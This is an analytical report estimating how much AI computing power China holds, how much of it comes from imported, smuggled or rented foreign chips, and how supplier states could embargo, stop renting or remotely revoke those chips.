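# How much AI capability a state keeps after losing access to its imported chips

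## What does it mean for a state to lose its imported chips?

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend series, built to do the many parallel calculations that AI models need. Few states can make them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most complex lithography machines. Other states buy finished chips or rent time on them, so they depend on the governments with authority over these firms. The United States began to use that dependence broadly in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced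 AI chips to China, and it has tightened and loosened the rules several times since.

"Losing" imported chips can mean different things. A ban on new sales leaves every delivered chip running. A foreign cloud company that closes an account cuts off rented computing power overnight but doesn't affect the chips the state possesses. Whether a state can absorb a cutoff, meaning it can still meet a stated aim within a stated time, depends heavily on which of these has happened.

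### Models, chips and a unit to count them in

Training is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. Anyone who has the weights can do inference on any suitable hardware, without help from the firm that designed the chips. So a state that loses chips keeps the models stored on its own disks, but loses some of its capacity to run them and to train new ones.

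Training is harder than inference to do with a depleted stock of chips. A frontier project uses tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, and in a large training run they have to work together. Inference consists of separate requests, and a small group of chips can serve each one.

Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is of little use. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of shipments, defines a chip's H100e as its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one H100. Eight-bit numbers are imprecise, but AI developers now use them widely for inference, and the major laboratories also use them for training.

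Take the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the fourth quarter of 2026 when it presented its chip roadmap in September 2025. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, an analyst firm's account of the event, gives its 8-bit speed as 1 PFLOPS, a quadrillion operations per second, and the trade publication Converge Digest reports the same figure. The H100 peaks at about 1.98 PFLOPS. Then

1 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 0.51 H100e,

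and it takes roughly 200,000 of Huawei's chips to match 100,000 H100s on paper. The same sum gives 0.26 H100e for the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, which Epoch AI rates at 512 trillion operations per second.

A chip's H100e score reflects its computing power but not how fast it can read from memory. Huawei's 950 comes in two variants, and Epoch AI reports that both use the same compute die, so both score about half an H100e. But the 950PR moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT at 4. A model writes an answer one small piece at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each piece, so the 950DT should be a good deal faster at this. Computing power and inference capacity also grow at different rates worldwide. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of findings, the world's capacity for agentic inference (models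 working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. H100e is still the best common unit available, but it is more reliable for comparing stocks of similar chips than for predicting what a mixed stock will do.

### Four losses

A state's installed stock is the chips it already has in working order, as distinct from the flow of new chips that would have joined them. For example, a state's firms might use 1 million H100e, with 300,000 from domestic accelerators, 500,000 from imported chips in the state's own data centres, and 200,000 from chips rented in data centres abroad.

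An embargo stops new sales, so this state keeps its million chips but its stock stops growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At a steady pace like that, chips shipped in the latest two years provide about 84% of all the computing power ever shipped (1 − 2^(−24/9)). A state that had been keeping pace with the world and then got no new chips for two years would end up with about a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

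The American controls on chips for China have mostly worked this way, by ending the flow of new chips. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, variants made to comply with the first rules, until the government banned them in October 2023. It sold the much weaker H20 from February 2024 until April 2025, when the government stopped that as well. An embargo on components can also slow a state's own production of accelerators. Huawei relied on imported HBM and on processor dies from TSMC until tighter controls cut off those supplies.

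Losing repairs and software updates reduces a state's stock of working chips gradually, and the effect is hard to quantify. Failed boards are not replaced, security holes stay open, and the supplier's software no longer gains support for new kinds of model. But everything that ran before the cut still runs the day after, and a state with good engineers can do some of the maintenance itself by taking parts from dead machines and writing its own patches. Epoch AI estimates that a data-centre chip typically lasts three to six years with normal support. Nobody seems to have publicly measured how much sooner chips fail without it.

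The state loses the 200,000 rented H100e in the example as soon as the foreign operators close its accounts, and it keeps none of that hardware to repair, hide or reverse-engineer. It also loses any model weights stored only on the foreign servers, which is a good reason to keep copies at home. The ability to cut off access makes renting attractive to the supplier, as Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue in their commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*.

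Revocation happens when chips that the state has bought and installed stop working because the supplier has withdrawn their permission to run. Of the four, only revocation immediately removes computing power inside the state's borders. If half of the imported chips in the example had a revocation mechanism, the supplier side could cut off 250,000 H100e inside the state and 200,000 abroad. The reachable share of the state's computing power would then be 45%, and the retained share, which still works after the cut, would be 55%. If none of the chips had the mechanism, the reachable share would be 20%.

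### How revocation would work

There are two basic designs for an off-switch. In the simpler one, the chip shuts down when it receives a command from the supplier. In the other, the chip stops working when its permission to run expires. The owner of a data centre controls every cable that goes into it, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that an owner can therefore block any "stop" signal, so only the second design is reliable.

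The other design is the operating licence. Each chip contains a security module. An authority, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, issues a cryptographically signed licence for that particular chip with an expiry date. The chip computes normally while the licence is valid, but if it expires before a new one arrives, the module blocks the chip. An owner who disconnects the chip from the network to keep out hostile messages also keeps out the renewal, unless the supplier is willing to deliver it some other way.

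The length of the licence determines how soon a state loses the use of its chips. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that must install new firmware every three months or stop working. A state that lost access the day after a renewal would have almost three months of full use left, and could use that time to finish a training run or move important work to other hardware. A supplier could shorten the interval, but it would have to do so in advance, and customers would notice. Under such a rule, losing updates also means losing the chips.

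Revocation can be partial. Petrie and colleagues discuss a "baseline ruleset" that a chip could revert to when its licence lapses. The chip might still run in small clusters, or run specific models the authorities had already approved. A state in that position would lose large-scale training but keep a fair amount of inference. Petrie and colleagues also consider licences that any one of several governments could sign, so that no single supplier state could switch off another state's chips alone.

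Locating a chip does not stop it working, though people often confuse tracking chips with disabling them. *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026), a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses a system that locates a chip through signals exchanged with servers at known places. It concludes that the system would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have had too little attention. Nvidia has also developed a tool for tracking where chips are. The review *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise treats location checks and licensing separately. Petrie and colleagues describe one variant that combines them, in which a chip refuses to run unless a trusted server confirms its position. Whoever runs the servers could then disable a chip by not responding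 to it.

### Where the idea comes from, and how far it has got

The first careful statements of this idea date from early 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed the operating licence much as described above. The aim was to enforce export controls better, so the renewals would stop if an owner turned out to have obtained a chip illegally. At about the same time, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described a similar mechanism called "offline licensing".

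Some later proposals aimed for quick deployment, and others for resistance to tampering. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) argued that existing chips with certain common security features could get a licence check through a firmware update within a year. A memo of July 2024, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), asked for a check that rule-makers could reprogram without new hardware and that nobody could bypass, even by skilled physical tampering, without permanently ruining the chip. That August, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, which preceded their 2025 report. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a follow-up to the firmware design, acknowledges that firmware could be vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak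 point. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which checks for authorisation separately.

Nearly all of this is still only proposed. CNAS notes that some commercial hardware already uses operating licences, and that leading chips have many of the necessary parts. But the commercial versions do not have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to harden them adequately. A state that has just lost its chips is the worst case for the designer, because it has the hardware and laboratories and no longer has any reason to hide what it is doing. Seals that only reveal tampering are useless against such a state, because they depend on inspectors, whom it will not let in.

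Revocation also takes time to become effective, because a supplier can revoke only chips that contain the mechanism. Adding it to chips already delivered through a firmware update requires the owner to install the update, which a government expecting a cutoff would presumably forbid. New chips could quickly make up most of the stock, however, because recent shipments dominate any growing stock. If every chip sold from some date had a working licence check, and sales grew at the world's current pace, more than four-fifths of the imported stock would be revocable after two years. That only happens if the supplier keeps selling, so an embargo would limit how much of the stock the supplier could later switch off.

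### What is left, and compared with whom

A state's absolute capability is what it can still do with its remaining chips and models. Immediately after any of the four losses, a model on a surviving chip works as well as it did before. With half its chips, the state can serve about half as many requests at once, or complete the same training run in about twice the time. This is a serious loss for some purposes and a minor one for others.

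Relative capability is how the state compares with its rivals, and it can fall sharply while absolute capability stays the same. Suppose a state holds a tenth of the world's computing power and receives no more, while everyone else's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for new capacity. Its share falls to about 4% after one year and under 2% after two, even if all its chips still work. Epoch AI finds that roughly a tenth of AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, counting the chips China makes itself, against 72% in the United States. China would go on making chips, so this calculation overstates its decline. Aging chips also reduce relative capability. For leading chips from 2017 onwards, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across individual designs.

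Whether absolute or relative capability matters more depends on what the state wants the chips for. Translating documents, reading medical scans and steering drones against an opponent without AI depend on absolute capability, and an old stock of chips may be enough for years. Defending networks against a rival that attacks with the newest models depends mostly on relative capability. A state can also fall short in absolute terms while keeping its relative position. If a war or an earthquake stopped production at TSMC, nearly every state, including the United States, would lose its supply of new chips at once, and a state could lose years of expected growth while hardly moving in the ranking.

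## How much computing power does China hold, and how much of it is foreign?

China's government publishes a total for the country's AI computing power but no breakdown by origin, so the foreign share has to be estimated from company accounts, court papers and press reports. The most complete attempt is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria wrote in spring 2026 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. He counted about 2.8 million H100e in total, including chips that Chinese firms had bought legally from abroad, smuggled chips, chips that Chinese firms had designed themselves, and chips in foreign data centres that Chinese users could use remotely.

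| Line | Best estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | How many early A100s went to China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | How much smuggling nobody has noticed |
| Domestic accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Conversion to H100e, exact unit counts |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Which cloud firms serve Chinese customers |
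| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Foreign chips account for 1.94 million H100e, or 68%, of the computing power China holds. More than half of that foreign computing power is outside the country. The computing power inside China is split almost evenly, with 915,000 H100e from foreign chips and 904,000 from domestic ones. Chips count as domestic here if a Chinese company designed them, but many of the Huawei chips in that category contain foreign dies or memory.

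The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors on the four lines are independent, that is too wide for a 90% range, because all four are unlikely to be at their low ends at once. Treating them as independent gives something like 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the lines can overlap. A chip that leaves a Malaysian data centre for China moves from "rented" to "smuggled", and it could easily be counted on both lines from separate press reports. The wider range is probably safer.

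ChinaTalk compares its total with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100e worldwide, which gives China about 14%. Epoch AI's customs-based data give a lower share, roughly a tenth, because they cover only chips that ended up in China. The three categories in ChinaTalk's total that are inside the country come to 1.82 million H100e, or 9% of 20 million, which is consistent with that share.

### Legal imports and domestic accelerators

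The estimate of legal purchases is the most certain, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Before the export rules of October 2022, Chinese buyers bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. They then bought about 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s while those were legal. Nvidia made those three chips for China, so their sales are easy to attribute. It sold the A100 worldwide, so ChinaTalk has to estimate China's share, and most of the uncertainty in the legal total comes from that estimate.

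These chips differ widely in computing power. An H800 counts as one H100e, an A800 as about a third, and an H20 as only 0.15. The 1.5 million H20s therefore add 224,000 H100e, less than twice as much as the H800s, although there are about thirteen times as many H20s.

Huawei supplies over three-quarters of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's count, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100 equivalents, or H100e) and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs (499,000 H100e). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head comes next, with 470,000 chips equal to 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin together add 96,000 H100e. Five smaller designers contribute about 37,000 H100e, though the count for three of them stops around the middle of 2025. ChinaTalk leaves out firms such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise because it found no usable specifications for their chips.

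Leaving out some firms lowers the domestic figure, but counting each chip at its rated speed may inflate it. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei's chips and software had not yet appeared in ClusterMAX, an independent rating of AI computing clusters. The calculation also doesn't subtract burnt-out chips, whether domestic or foreign.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed. That comparison left out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI added to its ownership data on 30 April 2026. On ChinaTalk's figures, Huawei accounts for 701,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's legal sales for 441,000. Adding the smuggled chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, puts Nvidia ahead, at roughly 890,000.

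### Chips rented abroad

The largest line is also the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range, adds up the result, and repeats this many thousands of times to show how much the total varies. The inputs are the likely sizes of particular projects. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that links Oracle with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The simulation also includes Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and allowances for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports. A multiplier then accounts for undiscovered rentals. Only a few inputs, such as the facilities of the Chinese firm INF Tech, rest on confirmed chip counts.

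The cloud companies hold better data. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required cloud firms to identify their customers, and ChinaTalk argues that the Commerce Department should put it into effect.

Renting of this kind is mostly legal. Chinese companies may generally use restricted chips abroad as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The amount of computing power they can rent this way therefore depends on American rules as well as on the market, and Washington could reduce it by changing those rules.

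Other customers could also rent some of the million H100e counted as rented, so the figure measures the computing power available to Chinese users, who may not be using all of it at any moment.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use this capacity for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending signals between China and distant data centres. This argument seems weak, because the constant exchange of data between chips during training happens inside the data centre. The developer only has to get the training data in and the finished model out. Fortune (2025) recounts a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and bring the models home. Rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad, which one reader raised in reply to ChinaTalk's article, look like a more serious obstacle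 than distance.

### The same total from the demand side

A day after Zakaria's article, his colleague Nick Corvino published *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He estimated how much computing Chinese users and laboratories consume and inferred the number of chips from that. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two say they compared figures only after both had finished.

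Corvino starts with inference, which he thinks would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Ordinary chatbot users account for surprisingly little of this. About 300 million people who send a few short queries a day need only about 1,000 H100e. The largest item is business use, at 50,000. To get that, he took OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, this comes to

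(200 × 10¹² + 9,000 × 10¹⁰) ÷ 800,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e

for OpenAI's customers alone. He then added the other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese businesses use 40% as much as American ones. Recommendation systems for shopping and video apps get 30,000 H100e. Surveillance, military and industrial uses get 45,000, the number in which he has the least confidence.

For training, he starts with the run that produced DeepSeek's V3 model, which the company said used 2.788 million H800-hours. He raises this by half because he assumes Chinese laboratories understate their use. He then scales it up across five major laboratories, ten mid-tier ones and five state or military-linked ones, and adds computing time for failed runs, experiments and video models. The annual total is about 298 million H100-equivalent hours. He assumes a training cluster is active for four months a year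 at 80% utilisation, or 2,336 hours.

The rest is three divisions:

- Inference: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e, because deployed inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time.
- Training: 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e.
- Whole fleet: (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e, because he assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in operation at a given moment.

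The last step divides the earlier result by 20%, which multiplies it by five. The 20% comes from conversations and a commonly proposed range of 10% to 30%. Using 30% gives 1.9 million, and using 10% gives 5.6 million. Almost any plausible supply count would have fallen between those two totals, so the match is much weaker evidence than it looks.

Corvino's division by 20% also counts idle chips twice. He defines the 20% as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but the 559,000 H100e he divides already include idle chips, because he has divided by 55% for inference and allowed for eight idle months in training. The chips actually running average about 237,000 H100e for inference and 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the year). Dividing their total of 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The original calculation could be defended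 if the 20% meant the share of chips that have reached a working cluster, but then four out of five Chinese chips would be in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, which is hard to believe when China is short of chips.

The two totals also measure slightly different things. Corvino's covers chips China has procured, including those in transit, whereas over a third of Zakaria's is rented. If the workloads in the demand estimate are roughly right, Chinese firms need at least half a million H100e to run them, and they plainly have more than that.

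### How much have smugglers brought in?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from this paper and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, ChinaTalk ran its own simulation, which gave 312,000 H100e. It had raised the estimate from 240,000 in response to news that prosecutors had charged people at the American server maker Supermicro.

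Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale*, which Isabel Juniewicz published at the end of April 2026, attempts a more elaborate estimate of the same quantity. The estimate is based on both ends of the smuggling route, where chips leave legitimate supply chains and where someone in China sells them or hands them over to the final user.

On the diversion side, Juniewicz listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of that:

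- **Supermicro:** about 141,000 H100e. American prosecutors allege that employees sent servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and suggests that at least half of the whole amount did.
- **Megaspeed:** about 111,000 H100e. This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them when it checked.

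The model then treats the reports as about 80% accurate and gives each big case its own range. Between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers may have reached China, along with up to 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips. The model then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

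A rough calculation with middle values shows how this works. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips is about 106,000 H100e, half of the Megaspeed chips is about 55,000, and the smaller cases add 30,000. 80% of that total is 153,000. If this is a quarter of the true amount, smugglers brought in about 610,000 H100e, near the full model's median of 530,000 (90% range 180,000 to 1.6 million). A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million instead, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Juniewicz gives the range as 10% to 80% in her main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote, and says the evidence isn't enough to determine where in the range the true rate lies.

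The resale side of the model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists have found many dealers, since selling these chips isn't illegal in China. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Individual dealers' sales range from a few dozen chips a month to a single order of 2,000. The model uses 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the American ban on the H20 sent buyers to the grey market and the Financial Times traced over $1 billion in sales. Since some buyers arrange their own imports, the model scales up the total on the assumption that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. The resale estimate is about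 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two sides' estimates, with more weight on diversion, gives 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either side's partly because of the averaging, which works best if their errors are unrelated. But the two sides share some evidence. Several brokers appear in both lists, and some of the Supermicro servers in the Financial Times report may be the same ones that prosecutors describe, so the true uncertainty is probably closer to that of either side alone.

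| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in which chips were smuggled than in how many. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or similar chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which count for about 2.5 H100e each. It also reads the CNAS figure for 2024 as including many A100s, so the 140,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's ledger should perhaps be nearer 100,000. Chips and H100e are easy to confuse here. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025, which is close both to Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips (about 660,000 H100e) and to ChinaTalk's figure in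 H100e.

If ChinaTalk's ledger used Epoch AI's median, its total would rise to about 3.05 million H100e, and the foreign share of the chips inside China would rise from 50% to 55%. With the top of Epoch AI's range, the foreign share would be about 70%.

### Evidence since the spring

Research from the second half of 2026 provides stronger evidence that the smuggling routes exist than of how many chips pass through them. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, and that 50 shipments worth $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted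 Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025.

Together these purchases and shipments come to $15 million, less than 1% of the value of the alleged Supermicro diversions. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because C4ADS counted only chips that documents name explicitly, and large smugglers have good reason to mislabel their goods. For example, Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Malaysian authorities stopped servers that someone had declared as electric components.

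Chinese customs statistics offer a way around false labels. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. The gap suggests that large quantities of chips went through Malaysia alone, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and the gap may include chips from cases already on Epoch AI's list.

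The Megaspeed case has become harder to judge. According to Grunewald, Nvidia now says that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Nvidia told American officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Megaspeed is right, the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e, and the 50,000 chips belong on the rented line. But The Information has reported claims that an executive linked to Megaspeed helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, and nobody knows how many of those are among the chips Megaspeed bought.

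Legal sales have resumed since December 2025, but far fewer chips have been delivered than licensed. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, reports from congressional disclosures that the American government approved 879,868 chips for China out of 3.4 million requested. The disclosures listed large orders for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped sending the licensed products. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these add less than a tenth to the total for legally imported chips. Delivering every approved chip would have roughly tripled that total.

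According to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, Epoch AI's import data through June 2026 show that China has received 18% of the world's AI chips by number since 2022 but under 10% by computing power, and that the American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. If the world's stock has kept growing about 2.6-fold a year from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, it had reached roughly 32 million by June. A tenth of that, about 3.2 million H100e, is a rough ceiling for the chips inside China then.

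### Official totals and card counts

According to a Chinese government speech pointed out by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, China had 1,590,000 PFLOPS (1,590 exaflops) of AI computing power at the end of 2025. The equivalent number of H100s depends on the precision of the arithmetic, since chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, 0.99 in 16-bit and 0.067 in 32-bit. The official total would therefore equal about 0.8 million H100s at 8-bit precision, 1.6 million at 16-bit or 24 million at 32-bit.

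The 32-bit reading gives China more computing power than Epoch AI estimates for the whole world. The 8-bit reading gives it fewer H100e than ChinaTalk counts in domestic accelerators alone. That leaves 16-bit, which is also the usual basis for Chinese official figures on AI computing. The 16-bit reading gives 1.6 million H100e, 12% below ChinaTalk's 1.82 million for chips inside the country. ChinaTalk's full 2.8 million isn't comparable because it includes data centres in Malaysia, which a national total wouldn't. The 12% gap could come from smuggled chips that their owners don't report, or from broken and uninstalled ones. Official statistics may also include older chips that ChinaTalk ignores, which would raise the official total.

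Reports that suppliers shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China in 2025 are harder to reconcile with ChinaTalk's ledger. Its legal and domestic lines contain about 4.4 million chips across all years, many of them delivered before 2025. Differences in definition must explain part of the gap. A card count gives a cheap inference card the same weight as a Blackwell, and the ledger omits some small designers and stops early for others. If the 4 million cards were on average as fast as an H20, they would total 600,000 H100e. At the average speed of the chips in ChinaTalk's legal and domestic lines, about 0.31 H100e, they would total 1.2 million. Even the lower figure is a lot for one year, and if the card count is right, the domestic line is the most likely to be too low.

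### What changes with a different unit

A count in H100e can greatly understate how useful the H20 is for inference. To satisfy the export rules, Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to about 15% of an H100's but left it with faster memory, at about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35. The H20 is slower at reading a user's request, which takes mostly arithmetic, but it can beat an H100 at writing the response, which depends mostly on memory speed. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably the better chip for inference overall.

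The 1.5 million H20s have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their H100e score. Huawei's 910C also rates higher by bandwidth, but only rises from about 0.77 to 0.96 of an H100. Measuring by bandwidth would therefore put the foreign share of computing power inside China above the 50% measured in H100e.

Measuring bandwidth alone overrates the H20, since a chip that processes input slowly keeps users waiting when requests are long. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index tries to account for more than bandwidth. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares hardware on arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. According to a Russian-language summary on ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model processes about 1,000 new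 tokens per request on top of 262,000 tokens of already stored context. This resembles the work of an AI agent that returns repeatedly to the same long task.

On this measure the GB300, a late Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. Blackwell chips provide about 73% of the world's capacity for this kind of inference but only 50% of its peak computing power. China's Blackwells, all foreign and either smuggled or rented in Southeast Asia, are therefore also more useful for such inference than the ledger suggests. But the index ignores software quality, and when Epoch AI checked it with the Chinese model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

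The H20's weakness in arithmetic does matter for training, and much of the stock inside China is of limited use for that purpose. Corvino writes that Chinese developers need their best chips for training, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells. ChinaTalk's figures for the H800 and all smuggled chips add up to about 570,000 H100e, less than a third of the computing power inside the country.

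## Which foreign chips could be cut off?

A government can remotely disable a chip it no longer controls only if the chip contains a mechanism for doing so. There is no public evidence that any chip delivered so far has one, so the foreign chips inside China are out of immediate reach. To cut off chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, a government needs only power over the data centre's operator. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule against renting such chips to Chinese firms without permission.

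The table takes ChinaTalk's estimates from spring 2026 and adds a line for the H200s that have entered China under newer export licences.

| Where the computing power comes from | H100e | Share of total | What the United States could cut off now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older legal imports | 460,000 | 16% | Repairs, updates and replacements, but not the chips |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | Future shipments |
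| H200s under newer licences | 40,000 | 1% | Undelivered orders |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | Most of it |
| Domestic accelerators | 904,000 | 31% | Foreign parts for new chips |

The reachable share is therefore at most about 36%. It would be 24% with ChinaTalk's low estimate for rented capacity and 49% with the high one, if the other lines stay the same.

### Chips already inside China

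An embargo would leave the older legal imports (A100s, A800s, H800s and H20s) running, but China's government has suspected that Washington could also interfere with chips already in China. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the United States agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors (hidden ways for outsiders to access or control it). The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It asked for documents but published no technical finding. On 5 August Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, denied that the company's chips had back doors, kill switches or spyware. He also argued against ever adding them, because a built-in switch would give hackers and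 hostile states a target. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the regulator later asked whether location features could let Americans into secure systems, and Nvidia firmly denied it.

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence by itself, since a company that admitted to a hidden switch would lose customers everywhere. The timing is better evidence. No American law required a disabling mechanism when Nvidia designed the H20, and it had sold nearly all of China's H20s before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Chinese engineers have also been able to examine H20s since 2024, and their government would gain a great deal from publishing a real back door. A dormant function could still exist, but Chinese planners can reasonably count on keeping the use of these chips if a cutoff came next month.

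Smuggled chips are the same models that Nvidia sells elsewhere, so the same reasoning applies. American prosecutors can charge the smugglers, and customs officers can seize shipments in transit, but neither can stop a server that is already running in Shenzhen. Ending support would also hurt owners of smuggled servers less than it would hurt legal buyers, because they never had much official support.

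The H200s came in under export licences, which are government permissions to ship a chip. There is no sign that the H200 needs a licence to run. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began deciding export licences for the H200 in China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. It attached conditions, including tests by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

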